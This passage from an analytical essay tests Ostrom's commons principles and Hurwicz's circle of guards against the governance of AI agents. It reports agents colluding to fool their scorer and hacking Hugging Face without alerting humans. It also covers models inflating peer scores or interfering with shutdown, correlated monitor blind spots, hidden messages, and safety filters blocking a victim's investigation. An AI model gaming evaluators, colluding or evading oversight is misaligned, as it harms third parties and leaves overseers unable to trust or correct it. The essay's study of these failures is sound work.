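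Ostrom also studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders who share an open pasture will ruin it, and many readers concluded that a government had to step in. Ostrom's group screened more than 500 case studies and found enough detail to compare 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of fishers. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, and 33 of the 44 fishing groups had informal rules about who could fish where. None of these communities ended cooperation for good after a single violation, which is the punishment theorists often assumed.

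Ostrom at first hoped to find the specific rules that made self-governing communities succeed. But her group counted 27 kinds of rule about who may join and 112 about who may take what, where and when, and the rules associated with success varied from place to place. She settled on eight broader features, which she called design principles, and restated them in her 2009 Nobel lecture. By then she was applying the idea of polycentric governance to forests and water systems around the world as well as to cities.

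### Eight principles on the canals of Valencia

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, have shared the water of the River Turia since the Middle Ages. In 1435, 84 of them met to approve written rules for two of the canals. Valencia is one of the main cases in Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, and it illustrates all eight principles.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. In Valencia the right to water belongs to particular plots of land, and nobody can sell it separately.
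2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more pay more. Farmers take water in a fixed order, with tighter limits in a drought, and pay for upkeep according to how much land they irrigate.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. The farmers on each canal elect its chief officer, the syndic.
4. Monitors watch both the users and the resource, and they either are users or answer to them.
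5. Penalties start low and rise for people who keep offending.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, close to home. The syndics hold a Water Court every Thursday outside the cathedral, without lawyers, and decide cases on the spot.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules. The Crown confirmed the farmers' water rights in the thirteenth century, and Spanish law still recognises the Water Court.
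8. If the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several layers. Each canal runs its own affairs, while the syndics decide together when to bring in the drought rules.

Much of the monitoring takes no extra effort, because farmers do it while irrigating their own fields. When one farmer's turn is ending, the next is already waiting at the gate, so each can stop the other from taking extra water. The farmers also pay ditch-riders, guards who patrol the canal and answer to the syndic. Guards in the region traditionally kept part of the fines, which gave them a reason to catch people. Both arrangements reduce second-order free-riding because the people who do the policing benefit from it.

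The fines are usually small compared with what extra water is worth in a drought, although a farmer who refuses to pay can lose his water. Ostrom thought small fines worked because most farmers were willing to obey as long as the others did too. An offender who is fined learns that his neighbours have noticed, and they learn that nobody is getting away with much. If a farmer stole water once to save a dying crop, a ruinous fine might turn him against the whole system. Lobstermen in Maine also increase penalties gradually for strangers who fish in their waters. They may start by tying a knot around the stranger's buoy as a warning, and cut his traps loose only if he keeps coming back.

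### Covenants with and without a sword

Field cases can't isolate the effect of any one feature, so Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied the problem in the laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. The title responds to Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are but words.

Eight players divided tokens between a safe market, which paid a fixed return, and a shared pool, which paid well when few tokens went in and badly when many did. Let X be the total number of tokens in the pool. The group's profit from the pool, beyond what the same tokens would have earned in the safe market, is proportional to

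X × (72 − X).

The group's profit peaks at 1,296, when the players invest 36 tokens in total. But a player who adds a token keeps the return on it, while the others bear most of the damage. If all eight act in their own interest, theory predicts that each will invest 8 tokens, for a total of 64. The profit then falls to 512, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

When players could not communicate, they invested even more than that. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, a proposal for governing AI agents that uses these experiments as a yardstick, put human efficiency without communication at 37 per cent. The researchers then varied what the players could do:

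- In some groups they could talk, either once or repeatedly, though nobody could enforce a promise. Players saw only the total in the pool, so when it was too high they scolded a cheat whom they could not identify. Repeated talk raised earnings a great deal.
- In others they could not talk but could pay a fee to fine another player. They did this far more often than theory predicts. The fines raised the profit from the pool, but once the fees and fines were subtracted the players ended up with substantially less.
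- Some groups could talk and then decide for themselves whether to adopt a system of fines. Those that adopted one earned about 90 per cent of the maximum even after subtracting the fines, because so few players broke the agreement.

Talk alone did not always work so well. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman et al., 2014) compares two environments. Groups reached nearly 100 per cent of the optimum in one, but only about 60 per cent in the other, where players had more tokens and so more scope for overuse.

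Hobbes was therefore wrong about covenants, at least on this small scale, and penalties did harm when players used them without an agreement. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports a later experiment that Ostrom helped to run, in which participants steered figures around a screen to harvest tokens. Communication again did more than penalties. Both results fit the public-goods experiments in which punishment helped some groups and hurt others.

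The source of a rule mattered too. In rural Colombia, Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues had villagers play a game about harvesting from a forest. Some villages could discuss what to do. In others, the researchers set a limit at the level best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding it. Villagers under the imposed limit took more from the forest than those who had only talked. A weak outside enforcer may therefore be worse than none, because people stop restraining themselves but have little reason to fear being penalized.

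### How well the principles hold up

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 91 later studies. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The nine mainly theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, while every kind of empirical study averaged at least 3.5, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

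They also coded 77 individual cases to test whether communities that satisfied a principle tended to manage their resource successfully. At least twice as many cases supported each principle as contradicted it. The association was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for every principle except nested layers, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The weaker evidence for nested layers matters for AI because enforcement across many countries would depend on such layers far more than a village irrigation system does.

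The support for Ostrom's principles does not seem to come from researchers finding what they were looking for. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles were, if anything, slightly more supportive than the 60 that did. It is harder to rule out that success produces some of the features Ostrom credits for it. A community with plenty of fish, for example, can keep its fines low and its meetings friendly.

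### Carrying the principles over to AI enforcers

One difficulty comes from Ostrom's own classification of goods. Water in a canal is a common-pool resource, but she listed the peace and security of a community as a public good, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. Monitoring takes little effort in Valencia because a farmer who steals water leaves the next farmer's field dry, and that farmer can see the theft and has the standing to object. When a closed community holds people captive, its neighbours lose nothing. The victims are the captives, and the community's leaders control whom they can talk to.

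Boundaries become harder to draw once members can copy themselves. Suppose five companies each run one AI agent in a group that decides by majority vote. If one company makes ten voting copies of its agent, it controls 11 of the 15 votes. The obvious remedy is to count the people or organisations responsible for the agents, which requires somebody to verify who owns each one. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list populations of agents that replicate and capture shared infrastructure among the possible failures. They also treat standards for agent identity as a gap.

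Ostrom's principle that people should help make the rules they live under would give a say to many more people than the agents' owners, since far more people would live under AI enforcement than would operate the enforcers. A member of a closed community has about as much at stake as anyone, but if the community's leaders cast its vote, they will vote against inspections. Sharing costs in proportion to benefits is also awkward. Valencia's farmers can divide a bill by acreage, but there is no agreed measure of how much each country gains when an attack is prevented.

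AI should make some monitoring easier. Software can continuously read shipping records, screen DNA orders and check whether a data centre is drawing more power than its owner declared. But AI agents can also be harder to monitor than farmers. They may hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, and Reid and colleagues warn that they may take far more actions than a human overseer can review.

Graduated sanctions carry over least well. They assume that the first offence is minor, that there will be a second, and that the community can live with the harm in the meantime. If a court meets weekly, an agent that breaks a rule once a minute will break it about 10,000 times between sessions. Fining the agent may achieve nothing, since its operator can delete it and start another with a clean record. The penalty therefore has to fall on the operator, and the first response has to be automatic. A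 temporary freeze would work as the first response because people can reverse it after a false alarm.

Even penalties that escalate quickly are no use if the first offence is a massacre, so they have to start with the preparations. Suppose every laboratory that can make dangerous pathogens has to report its work. A laboratory might get a call after one late report and an inspection after two, and its suppliers might stop selling it synthetic DNA after three. That could work for laboratories that want to stay in business. But these penalties don't reach a group in a rented laboratory that has never registered, so someone has to find that group and stop it by force.

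Quick local hearings should be easier to reproduce. An AI arbitrator could hear a dispute between two agents in seconds at almost no cost, and humans could take the cases that matter most. Nested layers also have fairly natural counterparts in the operator, the national regulator and an international body. Reid and colleagues show that central control weakens as more organisations are involved. When one organisation governs all the agents, it can reach every agent. When several organisations share a platform, they need agreed rules. On the open internet there is no central authority, and no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks.

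Ostrom's principles probably transfer most easily to the first of those settings, inside a single organisation. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies them to companies that employ both people and AI systems, and calls them "alignment operators", meaning mechanisms that change the payoffs to favour cooperation. A company's managers can switch off an AI system that ignores the rules, and its staff can turn to the courts, but rival states have neither protection against each other.

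### The state behind the canal

Nearly all of Ostrom's communities lie inside states. This is the most serious objection to using her work as evidence for order without a sovereign, and she concedes part of it in her principle about government recognition. A king confirmed the rights of Valencia's farmers. At Alanya, in Turkey, inshore fishers draw lots for fishing places each September and leave a signed copy of the list with the mayor and the gendarmes. In California, where she began her research, the people who were draining a coastal groundwater basin went to court and then asked the legislature for a special district.

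A state also supports a canal community in ways the canal's rules don't mention. It keeps out foreign armies and upholds the titles to the land that carries the water rights. A farmer who loses his case may well be richer than the syndics, but the state prevents him from coming back with a militia. The laboratory experiments had the same kind of support. Players chose whom to fine, but the experimenters collected every fine and paid all the earnings, and nobody could steal another player's tokens.

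If all this is necessary, the evidence doesn't transfer to a world where the parties governing themselves are the United States, China and a few AI companies able to defy both. Putting a state above them would create the sovereign that a polycentric order is supposed to avoid. Some proposals openly accept that they depend on existing states. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating certain AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with the four checking one another in a federal, polycentric system. They write that their proposals rely on the institutions of liberal-democratic states with market economies, and they leave other political systems to a separate inquiry.

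One reply from Ostrom and her followers is that the presence of a state can't explain why some communities succeed and others in the same country fail. Her colleagues compared irrigation systems in Nepal, eventually 229 of them, and found that farmer-governed systems were generally in better repair, shared water more fairly and produced more rice than government-run ones. This counts strongly against the idea that a central authority has to do the enforcing itself. It doesn't show that farmers could manage without any state, because a state was present in every case and may have been necessary.

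They can also point out that Ostrom asks for only minimal recognition from the state, and that some communities do without it. Maine's lobstermen have defended fishing territories that have no legal standing by cutting intruders' traps, which is illegal. They have settled who may fish where in defiance of the state, but the state still limits how far their quarrels can go, since a lobsterman who shot his rivals would go to prison.

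Vincent Ostrom made the most ambitious reply, and he aimed it directly at Hobbes. In his work on the American constitution, he argued that a people can bind its rulers without placing anyone above them, by dividing authority so that each office can check the others. A court can rule against a president, a legislature can impeach a judge, and voters can remove the legislators. None of these parties meets all four conditions for sovereignty. The United States shows that such an arrangement can last, but also that a dispute over who has the final say can end in war, as it did when eleven states claimed the right to leave in 1861.

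Elinor Ostrom applied the approach beyond the state in her writing on climate change, arguing that cities, firms and countries should act at their own levels instead of waiting for a global treaty. Her proposal had no world government to back it. But global emissions kept rising for years afterwards, so the example hardly proves that the approach works at that scale.

The replies show that a ruler need not do the everyday work of making rules, watching people and fining them, and often does it badly, but they don't show that a community can protect its arrangements from a member much stronger than the rest. Valencia has had powerful landowners, but Ostrom's account of its canals describes no farmer who could take the whole river.

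### Tests with AI agents

Researchers have begun testing AI agents on simplified versions of Ostrom's problems, and the results depend a good deal on whether someone has authority over the agents.

GovSim, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), had no such authority. Five agents built on language models shared a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decided how much to catch and then talked, and the remaining fish doubled, up to the limit. A full lake would refill if they took 50 tonnes in total, but would hold only 80 the next month if they took 60. As Ruan and Zhang note, even the best agents kept the resource alive in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. That result is dated, since the models are more than two years old. The agents also had no way to punish anyone or make a rule binding, so GovSim tests restraint and persuasion more than enforcement.

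*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), a successor study, adds enforcement. Five agents again share a fishery, but they can pass laws that penalise large catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. In one version the fishery can only just support all five, and in another the harvest alone cannot support them all. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted those laws down. No agent ranked above the others, although the paper's term "executable self-governance" suggests that the simulation carries out any law that passes.

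These failed votes are poor evidence that the agents would also refuse to act against a violator, though they resemble the failure that critics of plural enforcement expect, in which everyone sees the danger and the vote still fails. Some of the rejected laws would have expelled a member to starve, and members of an order that guarantees a harm floor should hesitate to pass a law like that.

Other studies deliberately give some agents authority. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) studies groups whose agents elect a leader. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives some agents more power than others, and in its case studies the powerful agents exploited the rest and misrepresented information to them. This suggests a risk with any enforcer in a privileged position, though these agents were in a closed simulation and no one had trained them for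 that role.

The closest parallel to the 1992 experiments is a 2025 replication by Dante with five language-model agents, which Ruan and Zhang describe. The agents reached 100 per cent efficiency when they had both covenants and sanctions, but failed when they could only communicate, whereas people had done well with communication alone. If the difference holds for newer models, a community of AI agents may need sanctions more than a village does, even though several of the models in the public-goods games were reluctant to use them.

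Ruan and Zhang also observe that earlier systems of this kind all assume a single owner. One organisation runs every agent and can change the rules at any time, so it holds final authority even when no agent in the simulation rules the others. They cite a survey of 52 designs for groups of language-model agents, 68 per cent of which made decisions by dictatorship or simple plurality voting.

AgentCity is their attempt to govern agents that belong to different owners. It divides power among agents, software and humans. Agents propose, debate and vote on rules, which become smart contracts (programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read). Ordinary software then does the work within those contracts. Humans judge the results. The system records an owner for every agent, so penalties fall on a person, who can't escape them by deleting the agent. If the judges are slow, automatic freezes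 halt suspicious activity, and an agent that performs badly gradually loses reputation and with it the chance of further work.

Humans hold the highest authority in AgentCity. Its founders write foundational contracts that set the system's purpose and hard limits, and only humans can amend them. Humans also set the terms on which the system evaluates agents, while the agents decide what work to do and on what budget. Software checks each proposed rule against the higher ones before it takes effect, which is supposed to make unconstitutional rules impossible rather than just punishable. Prevention suits irreversible harm better than Valencia's fines do, but this check binds agents only when they act through the contracts, so it wouldn't stop an agent from ordering chemicals by email.

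The founders have the last word on the rules, and the agents cannot remove them. But the founders fall short of being sovereign, because they cannot stop anyone from setting up a rival system and owners can take their agents elsewhere. Ruan and Zhang designed a pre-registered experiment in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a pool of resources and use it to produce things. The experiment can test whether holding owners responsible makes their agents cooperate, but its design assumes that most owners are reasonable and that existing legal systems can deal with the rest. If the owner is a government trying to become ruler, no court above it can collect the penalty, so the other owners would have to collect it themselves.

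## AI systems and human institutions watching one another

If the owners of AI systems have to collect penalties from one another, they first have to find out who has broken the rules. That takes monitors, whom a rival can bribe or fool. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. He was writing about husbands who set guards over their wives, but the question applies to any enforcer. A second guard can watch the first, but then someone has to watch the second, and so on. Hobbes stopped the regress by putting a sovereign at the top whom nobody watches, but a plural order has to stop it some other way.

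### A circle of guards

*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture (2007), suggested that the chain of guards could form a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Most of the difficulty is in meeting Hurwicz's condition for success, which is that watching actually makes the guards behave truthfully.

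Suppose guard 1 steals the treasure. Guard 2 ought to report him. If guard 1 has bribed guard 2, guard 3 ought to report guard 2 for keeping quiet. If guard 3 has taken a bribe as well, the only person watching him is the thief. One honest guard is therefore enough to expose the theft, but three dishonest ones have nothing to fear from each other. For the circle to hold:

- each guard must be able to see what the next one does;
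- a report must reach somebody who can act on it;
- a guard must gain more by reporting than by keeping quiet;
- the guards must be unable to strike a bargain that includes them all.

Guards in a larger circle have less reason to collude. If the treasure is worth 300 and three guards split it, each gets 100, and a guard whose honest career is worth 40 to him will collude. Ten guards would get only 30 each, so all of them would do better to stay honest. But this assumes that each guard's share shrinks as more guards join. Extra guards add no protection if the guards want something they can all enjoy at once, such as a piece of information, or if they want to help each other.

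How guards behave also depends on what they expect of each other. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Roger Myerson, 2009) reviews Hurwicz's theory of enforcement and suggests an alternative based on "curb sets". A set of strategies is a curb set if anyone who expects the others to stay within it does best by staying within it too. The same guards may have an honest set and a corrupt one, and could settle into either.

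Besides the circle, Hurwicz relied on people he called "intervenors", who he thought had ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or respect to discourage it in others. Voters can also end the regress by removing officials who fail to supervise their subordinates. In one of his examples, the members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials, who were outside the scheme and had the power to break it up, then set up a sting, partly because exposing the scheme would advance their careers.

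### Five monitors can fail as one

Suppose five AI systems inspect a laboratory's records for signs of a weapons programme, and each misses one violation in ten. If their errors are independent, all five miss a given violation with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of violations fall into a blind spot that all five share, perhaps because they learned from the same data. If c is the chance of hitting the shared blind spot, m is the rate at which each monitor misses other violations, and n is the number of monitors, the chance that they all miss is

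c + (1 − c) × mⁿ.

With c = 0.05, m = 0.1 and n = 5, this comes to 0.05001, or about one in twenty. The system now fails about 5,000 times as often. Testing the monitors separately would show only that each now misses 14.5 per cent of violations instead of 10.

Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, since fifty of them would still miss one violation in twenty. But if the five AI systems are joined by a human inspector who misses half of all violations but doesn't share their blind spot, the failure rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent.

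These figures also assume that violations occur at random, but a competent attacker will look for violations the monitors miss. An attacker with access to one monitor can test different attempts against it until one goes undetected, and that attempt may get past the other monitors too.

### How alike AI systems are

Nobody knows how large the shared blind spot of real AI monitors would be, but researchers have measured how far models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Errors overlapped more between models that shared a developer or an architecture, but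 larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across companies. An enforcer that buys monitors from five suppliers therefore gets less independence than it seems to.

The 60 per cent figure only counts questions that both models got wrong, so it does not give the chance that a second monitor will miss what the first one missed. Exam questions also differ from evidence of a hidden laboratory. The study shows that different brands of model do not make errors independently, but not how badly a given group of monitors would fail.

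Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so they designed a measure of similarity that corrects for this. They found that models gave higher grades to other models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Both studies used models that are now long outdated, and the trend may have changed. If it has continued, the monitors able to catch a very capable violator will also be the most likely to share its blind spots.

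Besides making the same mistakes by accident, a model may deliberately protect another. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues put models from several companies in scenarios where doing their job properly would lead to another model being shut down. Although nobody had told them to protect it, some inflated the other model's test scores or interfered with the shutdown. Because the scenarios were staged, they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they do show that an AI auditor may undermine mutual oversight even without being bribed.

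### Penalties against collusion

An order that relies on AI systems to check each other needs some way to keep them from colluding. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested one method in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of several products to make, and the price of each product fell as they made more of it. Earlier work had found that models in this position often divide the market without being told to collude, with each firm specialising in different products and keeping their prices high.

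The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

1. The firms simply pursued profit.
2. The firms' instructions also contained a written ban on collusion.
3. A public rulebook listed what counted as evidence of collusion, the penalties for it and the ways for a firm to regain good standing. One program turned market results into cases, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent log.

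Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs when the firms simply pursued profit and in 5.6 per cent under the rulebook. The written ban alone made no reliable difference. Ostrom's players, by contrast, often kept agreements that nobody could enforce. The ban differed from those agreements because the firms had neither discussed nor chosen it.

A plural order could use some features of the rulebook. The rulebook is public, so the firms know in advance what counts as a violation, as Hadfield and Weingast recommend. The system also creates a digital fingerprint of the rules, so anyone can check that nobody has secretly changed them. Rival parties could run the same program on the same data and compare results.

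But the experiment leaves out the problem that worried Juvenal. The programs that judged the firms had access to every market result and could impose any penalty in the rulebook. Hurwicz distinguishes between the legal game, which includes only permitted moves, and the true game, which also includes illegal ones. The firms could make forbidden deals with each other, but they could not bribe or hack the judge. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with the system that judged them.

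### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a closed environment, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service. Some agents then reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

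According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, another safety group. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

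Few of the agents objected to the attack. Of the 533 active on the board while it was under way, more than 90 per cent joined it. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators found one agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued but avoided steps that could have damaged Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the others for consent to email a real person to request access to data. One of them vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the third agent obeyed.

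None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. Others raised concerns on the message board, to the agents carrying out the attack.

Hundreds of potential guards could therefore see what was happening, and the circle still failed. The prize was a general method of cheating that any number of agents could use without leaving less for the rest, so each new recruit made the conspiracy stronger. Several agents even took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others.

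The agents also built a rough system of self-governance. They assigned owners to shared resources, let each other veto or pause actions, and began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. One agent did not respect these rules, giving the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. Even so, the episode is some evidence that AI agents can organise without a ruler. Their methods were similar to those Ostrom's farmers used to protect a canal, though the agents used them to cheat.

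The incident is close to a worst case for independence, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model and many shared the same problem. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with each other in some situations, which might explain their eagerness. According to OpenAI's own measurement, made after the incident, models are over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they run with the instructions and set-up of its public ChatGPT service. A company that offered to police the world with thousands of copies of one model would still rely on much the same arrangement.

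### Which institution found out

On June 27 an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alarm about an earlier run, and staff traced it to agents that were using the internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the service and shut it down. It resumed the tests on July 7 with new protections. According to its own report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with each other.

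Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company, which was the victim, caught the attack when its AI-assisted monitoring put together several suspicious signals. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, went to law enforcement, and announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 19, an alarm at OpenAI flagged agents moving through its internal systems. OpenAI's staff connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, when the two companies compared records and found the same stolen credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says about ten days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation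 to Hugging Face.

This supports the case for several centres of monitoring. Hugging Face had its own records and reason to look, and it did not depend on OpenAI to judge whether anything was wrong. However, it could detect the attack only once the attack reached it. That was soon enough to replace stolen passwords, but it would have been far too late if the attackers had been releasing a pathogen.

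### Refusal as a check

People can stop a violator who needs their help by refusing to give it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its AI system Claude, which sets out the values the company tries to train into it. According to the constitution, people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many hands, such as soldiers willing to fire and officials willing to carry out orders. When enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, that protection could disappear. The constitution therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands and to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Its criteria for legitimacy are whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are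 acting openly.

In Hurwicz's terms, Anthropic is trying to train AI systems to be intervenors. This goes further than the written ban in the market experiment, because Anthropic uses its constitution in training instead of just adding it to a prompt. An AI system's refusal to help could hinder the people in all three test cases. A closed community may need AI systems to read its members' messages and guard the gate, and a small group planning an attack may need one to help design a pathogen, which the constitution flatly forbids. A would-be ruler needs far more help than either group, so refusal should hinder him the most.

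The strength of this check depends on how independent the refusals are. In a human army, some soldiers will refuse an order that others obey, and the first refusals may encourage more. Copies of a model, however, make highly correlated choices, as the constitution acknowledges. If Claude recognises a coup, every copy may refuse at once, which would be more effective than a mutiny by some soldiers. But an argument that persuades one copy the coup is lawful may persuade them all.

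The more serious objection is that one company writes the values of every copy of Claude. Anthropic can tell Claude to refuse Anthropic's own orders, but it also decides how to train the next version. Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline models, and the company has others for specialised uses. A leader who wanted obedient AI soldiers could train a different model or retrain a stolen copy of Claude. An AI's promise to refuse therefore constrains a company only if outsiders can check what the company has trained and which systems it is running.

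Having several AI companies can help avoid shared blind spots if their monitors work differently. But on Hadfield and Weingast's account, the monitors also need to agree on what counts as a violation, or their separate refusals won't amount to effective enforcement. Systems from different developers should probably use a common list of the gravest wrongs but look for them in different ways.

Refusals can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The attacker faced no such restriction at the time, so the filters hindered only the victim. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, but stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. An AI system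 asked to help resist a coup could likewise mistake the resisters for plotters, since both may be gathering weapons in secret.

Refusing to help also doesn't alert anyone. The constitution asks Claude to report dangerous behaviour by other AI systems to the people it works for, which none of the agents in the OpenAI incident did. But it also tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing to outsiders for now, on the grounds that Claude's judgement is not yet reliable enough and society has not prepared for AI whistleblowing. This is a reasonable precaution against false accusations, but it means that if the people Claude works for are the violators, Claude can refuse to help them and someone else has to discover the violation.

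### What outsiders add

Outside evaluators examine an AI company's systems without working for it. After the July incident, two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which no outsider could otherwise have seen. Most of the detail about which agents joined or objected comes from the researchers' work.

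The terms show how much an invited evaluator depends on its host. The two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered. The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing them, and the investigators could not query the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. METR stands by its findings, and it deserves credit for disclosing the pressure. But an evaluator that needs the company's permission to return has less to gain from a damaging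 report than one with a right to enter.

There was too much data for the investigators to read themselves, so they also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Redwood Research reports that the analysing agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. Using a model from another developer might have reduced the risk of a shared blind spot, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face.

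METR wants future investigations to go deeper and examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the behaviour came from particular training runs, and whether the company's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. When METR's report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies won't grant it voluntarily.

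Courts can act without a company's consent, ordering it to hand over documents, questioning its staff under oath and making it compensate the victim. Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement made such action possible before anyone knew whom to accuse, although Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. But courts can discipline a company far more easily than their own government, which may ignore or replace the judges.

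Journalists can't compel anyone to talk, but they can give the other institutions a reason to act. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at the week from July 7 to 13. METR gives a formal period starting on June 26, but says virtually all the transcripts it reviewed dated from July 7 or later. Like the officials behind Hurwicz's sting, a reporter who exposes a scandal gains from it. But reporters depend on sources, and a closed community that filters its members' messages will filter messages to journalists first.

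### Judging systems more capable than oneself

All these institutions depend on people being able to understand what they are judging. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. A legislature can supervise a central bank because its members, with some help, can follow the bank's reasoning and assess its record. If an AI system understands its supervisors far better than they understand it, it may end up supervising them instead.

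Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligence with limited authority against six standards for legitimate government and finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions could deal with two of these, which concern the limits on the system's scope and the resilience of the arrangement. The other two need new political theory. Citizens could not follow the reasons for the system's decisions, and they would be permanently exposed to its power, however kindly it behaved.

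His most important point for a plural order is that legislative oversight, judicial review and public scrutiny are largely independent when the gap in ability is modest, but begin to fail together when it is very large, because each depends on the same human capacity to understand the system. A judge, a reporter and an auditor who all rely on one misleading explanation can make the same mistake, just as five monitors trained on the same data can.

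Dividing power among several AI systems might help, since each could point out what the others leave out. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. That is encouraging, but the debaters' advantage was having read a story that the judges could also have understood. Judging a debate is harder when the judges could never understand its subject. The method also needs debaters who really oppose each other, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were much more willing to help one another than to expose wrongdoing.

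People can avoid part of the problem by judging results instead of reasoning. The judging program in the market experiment could detect that the firms had divided the market without determining why. Hugging Face could tell that someone was using its credentials without understanding the agents' plans. Inspectors can also check whether a community's members are free to cross its border. A system much more capable than its inspectors might falsify these signs too, so inspectors should collect some of them with instruments the system doesn't control. They would still miss a plot that leaves no visible trace until it succeeds, or the early steps of a takeover if each looked lawful on its own.

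## Leaving as a check on those who hold power

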